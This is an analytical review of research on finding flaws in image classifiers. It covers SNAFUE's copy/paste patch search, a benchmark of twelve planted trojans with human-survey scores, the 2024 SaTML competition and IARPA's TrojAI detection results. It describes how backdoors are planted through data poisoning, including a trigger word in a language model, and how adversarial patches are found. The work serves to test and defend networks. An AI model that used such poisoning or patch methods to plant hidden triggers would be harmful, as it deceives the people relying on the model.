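4. Compute the cosine similarity between each natural image's list and each patch's weighted list. Rank the natural images by their highest similarity to any one patch.
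5. Drop every image for which the network, given only that image, places the target class among its ten most likely classes. Take the top 300 of the rest.
6. Paste each of the 300 at random positions into 50 validation photographs of the source class, and keep the ten images that raise the network's confidence in the target class most.

The natural images need no labels. They come from ImageNet's validation set, a smaller version of ImageNet called TinyImageNet, and two collections of annotated scenes and surfaces, plus four special images for a separate experiment. The sizes the paper lists for these sources add up to 245,457, so either the stated total or one of the sizes is off by 20,000. The program has to embed the natural images (compute their lists of activations) only once per network and can reuse the lists for every pair of classes.

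The penultimate layer is a sensible place to compare images because the network computes its logits directly from that layer's 512 numbers. Two images with the same 512 numbers therefore receive the same label, but this holds only for images seen alone at full size. In an attack, the pasted image covers 100 by 100 pixels of a 256 by 256 photograph, or about 15%, and the rest of the scene also affects the logits. The sixth step is essential because it is the only one that tests the natural images in the scenes they are meant to change.

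### A small example of the weighting

The weight for consistency uses the coefficient of variation $\mathrm{cv}_j$, which is the standard deviation of neuron $j$'s activation across the patches divided by its mean:

$$w_j = \max(0,\; 1 - \mathrm{cv}_j)$$

The weight for success uses $\delta_i$, the average amount by which patch $i$ raises the target class's confidence:

$$h_i = \frac{\delta_i - \delta_{\min}}{\delta_{\max} - \delta_{\min}}$$

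Suppose there are only three patches and three neurons, with these invented activations:

| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | $\delta_i$ | $h_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Patch 2 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Patch 3 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $\mathrm{cv}_j$ | 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.5 | | |
| $w_j$ | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | | |

The program multiplies each activation by the weight of its neuron and the weight of its patch. Patch 3 becomes (4.8, 0, 3), patch 2 becomes (2, 0, 1) and patch 1 becomes all zeros.

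Suppose two natural images have activations (5, 0, 3) and (5, 9, 3). Without weights, both closely match at least one patch, with cosine similarities of 1.00 and 0.97. With weights, the first image stays at 1.00 and the second falls to 0.54. The second image had matched patch 3 largely through neuron B, which fired for no other patch and so was probably a peculiarity of that one. Because the natural images keep their full lists of activations, the zero weight moves images that activate neuron B down the ranking rather than making the program ignore the neuron.

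The success weight has almost no effect if the program follows the formulas as written. Cosine similarity depends only on the direction of a list, so halving patch 2's list from (4, 0, 2) to (2, 0, 1) doesn't change its similarity to any natural image. The weight affects only the weakest patch, whose list becomes all zeros and so has no direction and can't match anything. SNAFUE would in effect use nine patches of equal importance, unless the released code applies the weights differently.

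### Repeating the nine known attacks

Casper and colleagues define the *success rate* of a patch as the share of source photographs that the network assigns to the target class with the patch, minus the share it assigns to that class without it. If the network labels 4 of 50 bees "fly" before the change and 29 afterwards, the success rate is 58% − 8% = 50%. The subtraction corrects for similar classes that the network often confuses even without a patch, but not for errors caused by the patch hiding the bee. The rates also appear to come from the same 50 photographs that the program used to choose the patches, so they are probably somewhat higher than they would be on new ones.

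The first test was to repeat the nine known attacks, three each from Carter and colleagues, Hernandez and colleagues, and the 2021 work with BigGAN. SNAFUE found successful patches for all nine pairs of classes. In most cases the patches showed features similar to those people had found, and some showed new ones.

Six of the nine attacks originally fooled a different network, InceptionV1 or ResNet50. If similar objects also fool a ResNet18, the errors probably come at least partly from the training photographs that the networks share. However, the researchers judged the similarity by eye and already knew what they hoped to see. The nine pairs were also an easy test because each was already known to allow a copy/paste attack.

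### Five thousand pairs of similar classes

For a broader test, the researchers paired each of the 1,000 classes, as a source, with the five classes that the network most often confuses with it. They tested ten natural patches for each of the 5,000 pairs, or 50,000 in total. Of these, 3,451 (6.9%) had a success rate of at least 50%. The best patch reached that rate for 963 of the 5,000 pairs, which is 19.3%, although the paper reports 19.5%.

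The paper also says that in all but one of the 5,000 pairs, some patch fooled the network on at least one photograph. This standard is easy to meet because each pair has 500 chances, with ten patches each tried on 50 photographs. If each chance had a 1% probability of success and they were independent, 99% of pairs would meet it.

In the clearest results, cats make the network label envelopes as cartons, and young children make it label tandem bicycles as tricycles. The researchers attribute these two errors to the training data, where cats presumably often sit in cartons. Other patches suggest that the network has failed to distinguish different things. Black and white birds push it towards "killer whale", parallel lines towards "spatula", and red or orange cars towards "fiddler crab". Dividing the errors into these two groups is plausible, but it rests on the researchers' judgement. Counting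 the cats in ImageNet's carton photographs would test whether the training data explains the carton error.

### What the control implies

As a control, Casper and colleagues cut patches from the centre of photographs of the target class and screened them in the same proportion as SNAFUE's. These patches had a success rate of 10.4%, higher than that of SNAFUE's patches, so an attacker who only wants the wrong label would do better to paste in a picture of the target.

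Such a picture reveals little about the network, though, because the target really is in the image. The control is more useful as a measure of how hard the task is. Even selected pictures of the target rarely make the network choose the target on half of the photographs, and SNAFUE's patches do so about two-thirds as often, although the fifth step has removed images that the network places near the target. The paper doesn't report how many of the 3,451 successful patches really show something else, but if most do, they represent a large number of strange errors.

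To measure what the synthetic patches contribute, a different control could pick 300 images at random from those that pass the filter and screen them in the same way. The paper has no such experiment, but its tests on 100 random pairs of classes give some reason to doubt that the synthetic patches contribute much. The final patches improved when the program screened more natural images, but training 64 synthetic patches instead of 4 made little difference. The researchers say this is because the synthetic patches are largely redundant, which also means that they may miss some of the network's weaknesses. It is therefore unclear how much of SNAFUE's success comes from matching activations and how much from trying 300 pictures and keeping the best.

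The 10.4% is compatible with the 2021 tests by Casper and colleagues, in which pictures of the target class raised its mean confidence to only about 0.002. Those tests used random target classes and arbitrary photographs, while the control used classes that the network already confuses. Suppose the network gives a photograph's true class a logit of 10, a similar class 9 and an unrelated class 0, and that a patch adds 3 to the logit of the class it shows. A patch showing the similar class raises that class's logit to 12, for a probability of 88% against the true class, while a patch showing the unrelated class raises that class's logit to only 3, for a probability of less than 0.1%.

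The patches in the control were also about two and a half times as large relative to the photograph, and the program kept the best of them, while the 2021 tests averaged over unselected pictures. The two studies attacked different networks. Given these differences, the figures don't contradict each other, and neither is a suitable baseline for the other experiment.

### From clothing to traffic

SNAFUE did much worse when the classes were unrelated. The researchers chose a case that matters in practice, a vehicle's vision system failing to detect pedestrians. They used ten types of clothing as source classes, because photographs of clothes often include people, and ten traffic-related classes as targets, such as "fire engine" and "street sign".

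Only one of the 1,000 natural patches for these 100 pairs fooled the network on at least half of the source photographs, while the synthetic patches usually did. 54% of the natural patches met the much weaker standard of fooling it on at least one photograph, and 87 of the 100 pairs had such a patch.

The natural patches worked less well than the synthetic ones, even though the program chose them for their similarity to the synthetic ones. Perhaps the available images didn't include the right objects, or similarity in the penultimate layer is too rough a guide. The synthetic patches may also owe their effect to hidden patterns that no ordinary object has. The paper doesn't establish whether the limitation is specific to SNAFUE or applies to copy/paste attacks generally. Pasting real fire engines onto photographs of clothes would help to settle this. If even those rarely produced "fire engine"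 at this size, the failure of other natural objects would be unsurprising.

The experiment provides little evidence about how often a vehicle would miss a pedestrian, because a classifier that gives each photograph one label does a different job from a system that detects people in a street scene.

### Five ways the search can fail

Casper and colleagues describe five kinds of failure, which can occur together. In the simplest, the available images contain no effective feature for SNAFUE to find.

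The program may also miss an effective image that is already in its pool. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, using deliberately planted flaws known as trojans. Four of the trojans were each triggered by a particular patch, which worked on more than 90% of the images it was meant for. They added the four patches to SNAFUE's pool of natural images, but its final ten included the right patch in only two of the four cases.

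A patch that effective would almost certainly survive the final screening, so the program must have lost the other two earlier, possibly at the filter in the fifth step. Two of the triggers work in any image, and the network may classify such a trigger as the target even on its own. The filter would then discard the most effective patch available because of that classification.

The filter can also fail to remove images that resemble the target class. In a search for patches that would make the network label a hippopotamus as an Indian elephant, SNAFUE returned pictures of African elephants. Any human viewer would see the resemblance, so this misclassification is much less interesting than one in which a picture of a cat makes the network label an envelope as a carton.

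The other two kinds of failure concern interpretation. The patches for the "damselfly" to "dragonfly" attack had so little in common visually that no simple description fitted them, while those for the attack between two dog breeds described earlier shared too many features. The paper gives one example of each problem but doesn't report how often each occurs, so its claim that SNAFUE found hundreds of easily describable flaws is hard to judge.

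### Can a program describe the result?

The researchers also tried to automate the interpretation. They used BLIP, a captioning model, to caption each of the ten patches from an attack, and ChatGPT 3.5 to summarize what the captions had in common. They tried this on the five attacks involving cats, children, birds, lines and cars.

ChatGPT's summaries for cats and children were right. Its summary for the black and white birds mentioned birds but not their colours, and its summary for the red and orange cars mentioned only vehicles, mainly cars. It found no common theme for the parallel lines. The researchers concluded that a person was clearly better at this task.

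The missing colours matter because the description is supposed to predict other attacks. If "birds" were the right explanation, a green parrot should work as well as a magpie. This kind of mistake was likely because ChatGPT was asked only what the successful images shared and was given no information about images that had failed, such as birds of other colours.

*Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces VisDiff, a method that looks for descriptions that fit one set of images better than another. It uses a newer version of BLIP to caption 20 images from each set, and GPT-4 to propose differences between the two groups of captions. It then uses CLIP to check every proposal against all the images and rank the proposals by how well they separate the sets. If the sets were magpies and parrots, "birds" would fit both equally well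 and rank low, while "black and white animals" would rank high.

On the hardest 50 pairs of image sets in Dunlap and colleagues' benchmark, VisDiff's top description scored 61%, and the best of its top five scored 80%, with half credit for partial matches. Giving GPT-4V the images themselves, arranged in a grid, gave slightly lower scores of 57% and 74%. Dunlap and colleagues did not apply VisDiff to copy/paste attacks, but every SNAFUE search already produces a suitable second set, the 290 images that reach the final screening but don't make the last ten.

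Nobody appears to have repeated SNAFUE's captioning experiment with newer models, so its poor result mainly reflects the models available in 2022. *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (2022) describes a classifier's errors in a similar way. It generates images, uses a pretrained model's activations to group the ones the classifier gets wrong, and captions each group.

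### Testing the description as well

A fully automatic method should also test its descriptions, because a fluent caption can be wrong. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built a program that does this using the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5. The program generates and edits images, records the scores a vision model gives them, and describes what the vision model relies on. It then uses an image generator to make two new sets of pictures of the object, one with the suspected feature and one without. If the two sets' scores don't differ enough, the program revises its description and tries again, usually finishing within two to four rounds.

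In one case, the program first concluded that a model recognized teddy bears by their educational setting. It narrowed this description after the new pictures showed that bears with a child interacting with them scored highest. It also found that YOLOv8, a detector trained for autonomous driving, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. This finding is more relevant to road safety than SNAFUE's clothing experiment because it concerns a model that actually detects people.

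The program looks for features that strengthen the correct label. A copy/paste attack needs a feature that produces a wrong label, but the same kind of test would work. To check the description "birds", the program could generate birds of many colours, paste them into the source photographs and record which ones produce the label "killer whale".

One can also search with words from the start, as Gandelsman and colleagues did for CLIP. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* describes TextCAVs, an entry that extends this idea to ordinary classifiers. It learns a linear conversion from CLIP's vectors to the classifier's activations, so that any word becomes a direction inside the classifier. The gradient then measures how strongly that direction affects a class. Casper and colleagues explain that the fully automatic version compares the suspect network with a normal one and keeps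 the concepts that affect only the suspect. This suits planted flaws but may miss a network's ordinary mistakes, because the normal network may make them too.

### Searching by trial alone

A later attack on image-and-text models finds its patches without using the attacked model's activations. In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) collected 87,000 logos, other graphics and snippets of text from a large dataset of web images. They removed text that exactly matched a class name, because writing the target's name on an image was already a known attack. They then pasted each item at random positions into ten images from each of the other classes and ranked the items by how often the model output the target class. Finally, they searched for the best position for the highest-ranked items, which was usually the top edge of the image.

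Their measure of success, unlike SNAFUE's, rules out items that succeed merely by hiding something important. For each test image, they cover the area where the item would go, and discard the image if the model no longer recognizes it. They also measure success on images not used in the search.

Single items fooled models such as CLIP and LLaVA up to 90% of the time, and combinations of text and graphics sometimes fooled them close to 100% of the time. Text worked best and graphics without text worked worst. These rates aren't comparable with SNAFUE's, because several tasks had only a few classes, such as smiling or not smiling. Some items also depict the target fairly directly. Those for "Japan" include red and white designs that resemble the Japanese flag, and a logo containing the word "Japan". As with the African elephants, a person would have to look at the successful items to separate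 surprising errors from reasonable answers.

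## Do these methods help people find flaws planted in a network?

When SNAFUE returns pictures of black and white birds for "killer whale", researchers can't look up whether "black and white birds" is the right description of the error, because no list exists of what the network has learned. A wrong description can seem as good as a right one, and researchers can't tell which flaws the search missed. They can avoid this problem by planting flaws themselves, so that they know what the method should find. If they have trained a network to label photographs of forks "cicada", a correct visualization of "cicada" should make people think of forks rather than, for example, ladders.

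The planted flaw is a trojan, and the fork is its trigger. In 2023, Casper and colleagues built a benchmark from twelve trojans to compare feature synthesis tools, which construct images to provoke a chosen output. They drew the target classes at random from ImageNet's 1,000. A person could guess that a network associates noodles with woks without looking inside it, but they would need evidence from the network to connect forks with cicadas.

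### How the trojans got into the network

The network was a ResNet50 that could already classify ImageNet photographs. The researchers trained it for two more passes over the training set, after altering or relabelling a small share of the images:

- For a patch trojan, they pasted a picture of 64 by 64 pixels into one training image in 3,000 and gave that image the target's label. They varied the patch's colours and position, added noise, and blurred its edges so that the network could not simply learn to react to a sharp outline.
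- For a style trojan, they redrew one image in 3,000 in the texture of another picture, such as a heap of jelly beans.
- For a natural-feature trojan, they edited no images. A detection program found photographs that already contained, say, a fork, and the researchers changed the labels of about one image in 1,500.

Half of the patch and style trojans affect only one source class. To make a green star affect only wallets, the group also pasted green stars into images of other things and left those labels correct, so the network had to learn the combination of star and wallet.

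| Type | Trigger | Planted error | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley emoji | Any image → bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Patch | Clownfish | Any image → albatross | 93.3% |
| Patch | Green star | Wallet → orangutan | 98.0% |
| Patch | Strawberry | Red wolf → goose | 92.0% |
| Style | Jaguar | Any image → vizsla | 98.1% |
| Style | Elephant skin | Any image → ice cream | 100% |
| Style | Jelly beans | Piggy bank → ruler | 96.0% |
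| Style | Wood grain | Ladle → capuchin | 82.0% |
| Natural feature | Fork | Any image → cicada | 30.8% |
| Natural feature | Apple | Any image → bucket | 38.7% |
| Natural feature | Sandwich | Any image → cellphone | 37.2% |
| Natural feature | Donut | Any image → spoonbill | 42.8% |

The extra training lowered the network's accuracy on clean validation images by 2.9 percentage points. The network learned the natural-feature trojans much less firmly than the others. Casper and colleagues think these may be the most realistic of the twelve, because any network trained on ImageNet learns similar associations, such as the one between forks and food.

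### What people recognized

The researchers tested nine tools. One was TABOR, an earlier method for reconstructing triggers, which searches for a small region and a pattern that together produce the target class. Four were versions of feature visualization. The other four were pixel-level patches, the feature-level adversaries of 2021, a new variant of these that retrains the image generator instead of adjusting its latents, and SNAFUE.

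Each tool produced 100 images per trojan, and the researchers kept the ten that best met the tool's objective. They surveyed 1,000 people, 100 for each tool and another 100 who saw the images from all nine. For every trojan, participants chose which of eight options the images most resembled. The wrong options were similar to the trigger in colour or meaning, and guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four trojans of each type and over all twelve.

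| Tool | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Feature visualization, inner neurons, Fourier | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Feature visualization, output neuron, Fourier | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Feature visualization, inner neurons, CPPN | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Feature visualization, output neuron, CPPN | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Pixel-level patches | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
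| Feature-level adversaries | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Feature-level adversaries, retrained generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

With every tool, survey participants identified the planted flaws less than 50% of the time on average. Feature-level adversaries did best, at 47%. Combining all nine tools added two points, which is not a statistically significant difference. The benchmark's lead author had also proposed feature-level adversaries, although the participants had no reason to favour them.

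Feature-level adversaries beat pixel-level patches by 17 points, but almost all of the advantage comes from three natural objects. With feature-level adversaries, 61% of participants recognized the apple, 99% the sandwich and 61% the donut, compared with 1%, 3% and 6% with pixel-level patches. The two methods were nearly level on the four patch trojans. One possible reason for the advantage is that BigGAN, the generator, was trained on ImageNet photographs. ImageNet has no class called "sandwich" or "donut", but it does have "cheeseburger", "bagel" and "Granny Smith", so BigGAN had been trained to generate close relatives of these triggers. This doesn't explain the result for the strawberry, which only 10% recognized from feature-level adversaries and 49% from pixel-level patches, even though "strawberry" is itself an ImageNet class.

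With 100 people per survey, the standard error of a single score is at most five points, so the choice of participants can't explain the gap, but the choice of trojans might. The difference between the two methods ranges from 39 points in favour of pixel-level patches (for the strawberry) to 96 points in favour of feature-level adversaries (for the sandwich). If we treat the twelve trojans as a sample of those the researchers could have planted, the standard error of the average gap is about 12 points. With a different twelve trojans, the average gap could plausibly disappear.

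For each of the eight patch and natural-feature trojans, at least one tool let more than two-thirds of participants find the trigger. Someone who always knew which tool to trust would have scored 89% on those eight, but the people who saw the images from all nine tools scored 70%. They often missed triggers that a tool had revealed because they couldn't tell which images to trust, and a developer would face the same problem.

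### Why chance is a poor yardstick

Twelve of the 108 scores for single tools are 0% or 1%. If 100 people were guessing, a score that low would occur about once in 40,000 surveys, so the participants evidently weren't guessing. They saw something in the images that resembled one of the wrong options more than the right one.

The same effect can produce a high score by accident. TABOR's images for the jelly-bean style looked almost like noise, but 45% of participants chose jelly beans, perhaps because speckled noise looks more like a heap of small coloured objects than like the alternatives. Casper and colleagues also suspect such coincidences. A score of 40% for one trojan is therefore weak evidence that a tool worked, while 95% is much stronger evidence. A survey using pictures unrelated to the network would have shown how often people choose each option anyway.

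No tool recovered the style trojans. TABOR had the highest average, 27%, but its output was noise. Weak triggers can't explain this, because the four styles changed the label in 82% to 100% of cases, far more often than the forks and apples that people recognized easily.

The researchers also ran the test with CLIP in place of people, because surveys cost money and a program could repeat the evaluation for every new tool. CLIP's average confidence in the right answer was no higher than 21% for any tool. The researchers concluded that human trials remain the best standard for now.

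### The same neuron, drawn in two ways

The four versions of feature visualization differ in which neurons they visualize and how they represent the image during optimization. A Fourier representation builds the image from waves of different frequencies, and the optimizer adjusts the strength of each wave. A compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) is a small neural network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, and the optimizer adjusts the network's weights. CPPN images tend to have smooth shapes and clear outlines.

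This second choice determined whether the method worked. For the output neuron of the target class, the average score was 12% with Fourier images, no better than guessing, and 37% with CPPN images. The score rose from 12% to 97% for the smiley emoji and from 10% to 83% for the fork. The classifier and the quantity to maximize were the same in both cases. An uninformative feature visualization is therefore poor evidence that the network has learned nothing of interest, because a different image representation might reveal something. The class impressions that failed to suggest a traffic light in 2021 came from the same software library, Lucent, and might have looked different with another representation.

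Visualizing the output neuron also worked better than visualizing neurons inside the network. For CPPN images, the rates were 37% and 24%. Both Fourier versions were at chance, so comparing them isn't informative. Casper and colleagues think the likely reasons are that several neurons together usually represent a feature such as a fork, and that the neurons that matter most for a class mostly detect things unrelated to the trojan. They take the result as a sign that it is difficult to learn about a network's overall behaviour from selected internal neurons.

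A third reason may be how the group selected those neurons. They ran ordinary validation images through the network, doubled the activation of one neuron at a time in the last layer before the output, and kept the ten neurons that raised the target's logit most on average. In a ResNet, doubling a neuron's activation adds its weight times its original activation to the logit. Suppose one neuron has a weight of 0.5 and an average activation of 1, while a fork detector has a weight of 3 but activates on only one photograph in 1,000, at strength 10. Doubling adds an average of 0.5 for the first neuron and 0.03 for the fork detector, which would probably miss the top ten. Because a rule based on ordinary images tends to miss neurons that respond to rare triggers, the result is stronger evidence against this way of choosing neurons than against visualizing neurons in general.

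### Saliency maps and the edge detector

Saliency methods mark the pixels in a given image that contributed most to the network's output. They can't reveal a trigger unless someone already has an image that contains it, so Casper and colleagues gave them this advantage by using 100 images with a patch trigger. They produced maps with 16 standard methods and measured how closely each map correlated with the true position of the patch, both for the ResNet50 and for a VGG19 with the same patch trojans.

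The researchers used an edge detector as a baseline, which marks outlines in the image without using the network. Only occlusion consistently beat it, though five other methods, including LIME and Shapley value sampling, did modestly better on average. Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and records how much the output changes, which suits a compact square trigger. According to the researchers, it is known to struggle with very small features, large features and sets of features.

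The measure is somewhat harsh on these methods. A 64-by-64-pixel patch covers about 8% of the image. A map that marked a tenth of the patch and nothing else would have a correlation of only about 0.3, although it would lead a person straight to the trigger. But the edge detector was scored the same way, so it is still surprising that most methods barely beat it.

Casper and colleagues conclude that feature synthesis tools "do more with less" because they find triggers without any examples. But they tested the two groups of tools differently, scoring attribution tools by pixel correlation and synthesis tools by people's answers. Someone who already had many misclassified photographs containing the same smiley emoji probably wouldn't need a tool to notice it.

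### The 2024 competition

The benchmark became a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the results page of the laboratory that ran it, entrants had until March 2024 to beat the combined tools' 49%, for a prize of $4,000. They had to submit ten images or captions for each of the twelve trojans, along with their code, and the organizers surveyed 100 people per entry. Four featured entries finished in this order:

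1. Yun and co-workers retrained BigGAN's generator to draw patches that produce the target class without resembling it, and kept the most effective patches from several training runs. They also looked for classes that the trojaned network confused but a clean network did not. This entry set a new record.
2. FEUD, by Moore and co-workers, redraws a pixel-level patch with a diffusion model, guided by an automatic caption.
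3. TextCAVs, by Nicolson, lists five concepts in words for each class instead of showing pictures.
4. Prototype Generation, by Tagade and Rumbelow, visualizes the output neuron with very few restrictions on the image, and rewards variety among the images. Tagade and Rumbelow gave up on simply maximizing the logit because the images then showed mostly the class's ordinary features, which drowned out the trojan.

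The final report of a US government research programme, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), gives FEUD's score for each trojan. These scores average 45%, slightly below the 47% of the original feature-level adversaries. Since FEUD came second, the two entries behind it can't have done better, and only the winner beat the 49% from the year before.

The captions show where FEUD went wrong. The clownfish caption was correct, and 92% of participants recognized the trigger. The apple caption mentioned someone holding a blue and green object, and 3% of participants recognized the trigger. The jaguar style caption described a dog standing in the grass. The target class for that trigger is the vizsla, a breed of dog, so FEUD had probably recovered the target instead of the trigger, despite a penalty meant to prevent this.

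The new entries also failed on style trojans. In their report on the competition, Casper and colleagues suggest that either current techniques can't make such triggers visible or ordinary survey participants can't recognize them.

### Four triggers that only the organizers knew

The network also contained four natural-feature trojans whose triggers the organizers had kept secret. Entrants could use any method to find them but had only one guess for each. The table shows the five sets of guesses, with a tick beside each guess the organizers accepted.

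| Entry | Spoon → lawn mower | Carrot → drum | Chair → coho salmon | Potted plant → punching bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and co-workers | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| TextCAVs | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| FEUD | ✓ | Basket | ✓ | ✓ |
| Prototype Generation | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | Christmas tree |
| SNAFUE, used by Nguyen | ✓ | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

These guesses are stronger evidence than the survey. Entrants had no list of eight options, so a coincidental resemblance was unlikely to lead them to the right word. The trojans were also weak, with success rates from 17.6% to 40.0%. TextCAVs finished third in the survey, but its inventor used it to find all four secret triggers. This is probably because the inventor knew how to read the output and could test further ideas, while the survey participants saw only a few words.

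Two of SNAFUE's three wrong guesses look like features of the target class. A barrel resembles a drum, and boxing gloves often appear with a punching bag. The African elephants that SNAFUE returned for "Indian elephant" were the same kind of mistake.

Both entries that found all four triggers compared the trojaned network with a clean one. This comparison helps much less with ordinary flaws, because the clean network may have them too.

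The benchmark also gives every tool in the survey the class that the trigger produces, such as "cicada", and the competition seems to have kept only the triggers secret. A developer who suspected a flaw somewhere in the network would have to inspect images for all 1,000 classes and decide which of their odd features matter. The survey doesn't measure how often people would see a trigger in the images of a class that has none.

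### Detecting a trojan without understanding it

TrojAI, the programme that published FEUD's scores, tested trojan detection on a much larger scale. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started it in 2019. Most of its detectors were meant to decide whether a network contains a trojan, without necessarily showing what the trigger looks like.

Two approaches emerged, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a network's weights without running the network. It is fast but becomes much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion, which TABOR uses, works backwards from the network's behaviour to an input that sets off the trojan. It takes far more computation, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew.

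TABOR's poor results with people don't contradict this, because the same kind of method can be good at detecting a trojan but bad at helping a person identify it. A detector can flag a network because a suspiciously small pattern changes every label, whether or not the pattern looks like anything. Reese and colleagues report that recovered triggers often lack identifiable features or combine them in unrecognizable ways, a problem FEUD was built to address.

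One experiment in the report tested whether sparse autoencoders would isolate a trigger word, "playfully", planted in a language model. If the autoencoder had learned a feature for the trojan, inputs containing "playfully" should have shared fewer active features with ordinary text in the poisoned model than in a clean one. They did in several layers, but harmless inputs did too, so the experimenters could not conclude that the autoencoder had found the trojan.

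### Are planted flaws easier to find than natural ones?

Casper and colleagues warn that planting a trojan tends to create a strong association between the trigger and the output, which may make the trojan much easier to find than a real flaw, so a good score on the benchmark doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. They are also unsure how much a bad score should count against a tool, because the benchmark has only twelve trojans and the test depends on the wording and choice of options.

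Results are mixed on whether stronger triggers make trojans easier to find. In the ImageNet survey, people did best on the natural-feature trojans, which had the weakest triggers. TrojAI compared its detectors on strong and weak triggers in language models, using a scale on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For models that answer questions about a text, weak triggers lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05. For larger language models, the four best detectors had perfect scores on strong triggers, but some of them did far worse on a set of 12 models with weaker triggers, with scores as low as guessing. A tool's results on trojans with strong triggers may therefore be a poor guide to how well it finds weaker associations.

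TrojAI also found that clean networks contain what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, which are shortcuts learned from ordinary training data, such as an association between cows and grass. The detectors sometimes reported these as planted, and the programme had to count those reports as false alarms. They would be successes for someone looking for the kind of error that a copy/paste attack exploits. However, some natural flaws would be hard to recognize in any picture. For example, in an exploratory analysis, a classifier that labels sites performed markedly differently on military facilities when the images were taken between eight and nine in the morning.

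*Pando*, a later benchmark, contains more than 720 models, each trained to follow a known decision tree. Software agents use interpretability methods to predict a model's decisions on new inputs, and the baseline is an agent that sees only examples of inputs and outputs. When the models gave no explanation of their decisions or a false one, agents using gradient-based methods beat this baseline, while agents using other interpretability methods struggled to. The ImageNet survey had no comparable baseline, such as a group of people who looked for the forks and apples by trying photographs on the network.

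## Are these attacks cheaper or more productive than gradient search and testing from outside?

The trojan survey used ten images per trojan from each tool, however much work they took to make. Its results therefore can't show whether an atlas or an image generator is worth the extra effort compared with an ordinary gradient attack, or with testing that uses only the network's outputs.

Each method takes computation, people's time and access to the network. A method that needs the weights is useless to someone who can only submit images. A method's productivity depends on the user's goal. An attacker mainly wants a high success rate, a tester wants previously unknown errors, and a developer needs errors that someone can describe and repair.

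### What a pixel-level patch achieves

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter and colleagues report that their atlas patches changed the label in about 2 in 5 images, and they call pixel-level patches "far more effective."

If anything, this understates the difference, because the pixel-level patch has the harder task. Brown's group wanted one patch that would produce "toaster" from any photograph, whereas each atlas patch only had to turn one class into a similar one, such as a frying pan into a wok. For each of a range of patch sizes, Brown and colleagues pasted their patches at random positions into 400 test images. They compared four things:

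- a patch trained on one ImageNet network and tested on the same network;
- a patch trained on five networks at once and tested on all five;
- a patch trained on four networks and tested on a fifth;
- an ordinary picture of a toaster, as a control.

"Adversarial Patch" plots success against patch size and gives no single rate. A picture of a toaster did far worse than the optimized patches, so gradient search is more effective than pasting in the target object. The 99% confidence with which a banana photograph was classified as "toaster" comes from one scene and one network.

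That network, VGG16, was among the five on which the group had trained the patch. The patch also had some effect on a phone app whose network they had not used, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. They hadn't adjusted the patch for printing, which may partly explain why it worked less well, but an attacker without access to the weights would probably still need a bigger patch.

### What an atlas costs

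According to Carter and colleagues, an atlas takes between several minutes and several hours to compute. Brown's paper gives no training time for a patch, but SNAFUE's settings allow a rough comparison. SNAFUE trains each synthetic patch on 64 batches of 32 images, which requires 2,048 forward passes through the network and as many backward passes. With the weights frozen, a backward pass takes about as long as a forward pass, so training one patch takes about as long as running roughly 4,100 forward passes.

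Building an atlas starts with running a million images through the network up to the chosen layer. If a pixel-level patch needs as much training as one of SNAFUE's, the same computation could train about 240 patches when the layer is near the output, or about half as many when it is halfway through the network. With the smaller sample of 100,000 images, it could train a tenth as many. The atlas also needs an optimized icon for every cell.

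One atlas can be used for every pair of classes, whereas gradient search has to produce a new patch for each target. Someone who wanted attacks for several hundred pairs might therefore use less computation with an atlas, but would have to inspect several hundred comparisons by eye. Carter and colleagues don't report how many hours they spent looking or how many comparisons they gave up on, so readers can't work out how much work a successful atlas patch takes.

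In return for that time, the person gets an idea such as the baseball, which gradient search would not have suggested.

### The gradient search inside the newer methods

Feature-level adversaries are a form of gradient search, so they can't avoid the computation it requires. Each training step takes more computation than it would for a pixel-level patch, because it also runs the generator and, for disguised patches, further networks. The method could only take less computation overall if it needed far fewer steps, which its inventors don't claim. The extra computation produces patches that people can more often describe and, in the seven-variant comparison, disguised patches that attack better.

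The whole 2021 project still took a modest amount of computing, which Casper and colleagues estimate at less than 400 hours, mostly on Nvidia Tesla K80 graphics cards. The comparison of seven variants alone required 1,750 disguised patches, so each patch took less than 14 minutes on average. The estimate doesn't include training BigGAN, which they obtained already trained, or the time people spent studying patches and choosing objects to paste.

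SNAFUE removes most of the human work but keeps the gradient search. For one pair of classes, training the synthetic patches takes

$$30 \times 64 \times 32 = 61{,}440$$

forward and backward passes, and screening 300 natural images on 50 photographs takes another 15,000 forward passes. The one-off embedding of 265,457 natural images, spread over the 5,000 pairs in the large experiment, adds 53 passes per pair. Casper and colleagues say that training the synthetic patches took up most of the running time, as these numbers would suggest.

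They describe SNAFUE as much more efficient than brute force, which would mean pasting every natural image into all 50 photographs. In the table, a backward pass counts the same as a forward pass, and the one-off embedding is left out. The last row is a hypothetical alternative that narrows down the candidates in stages.

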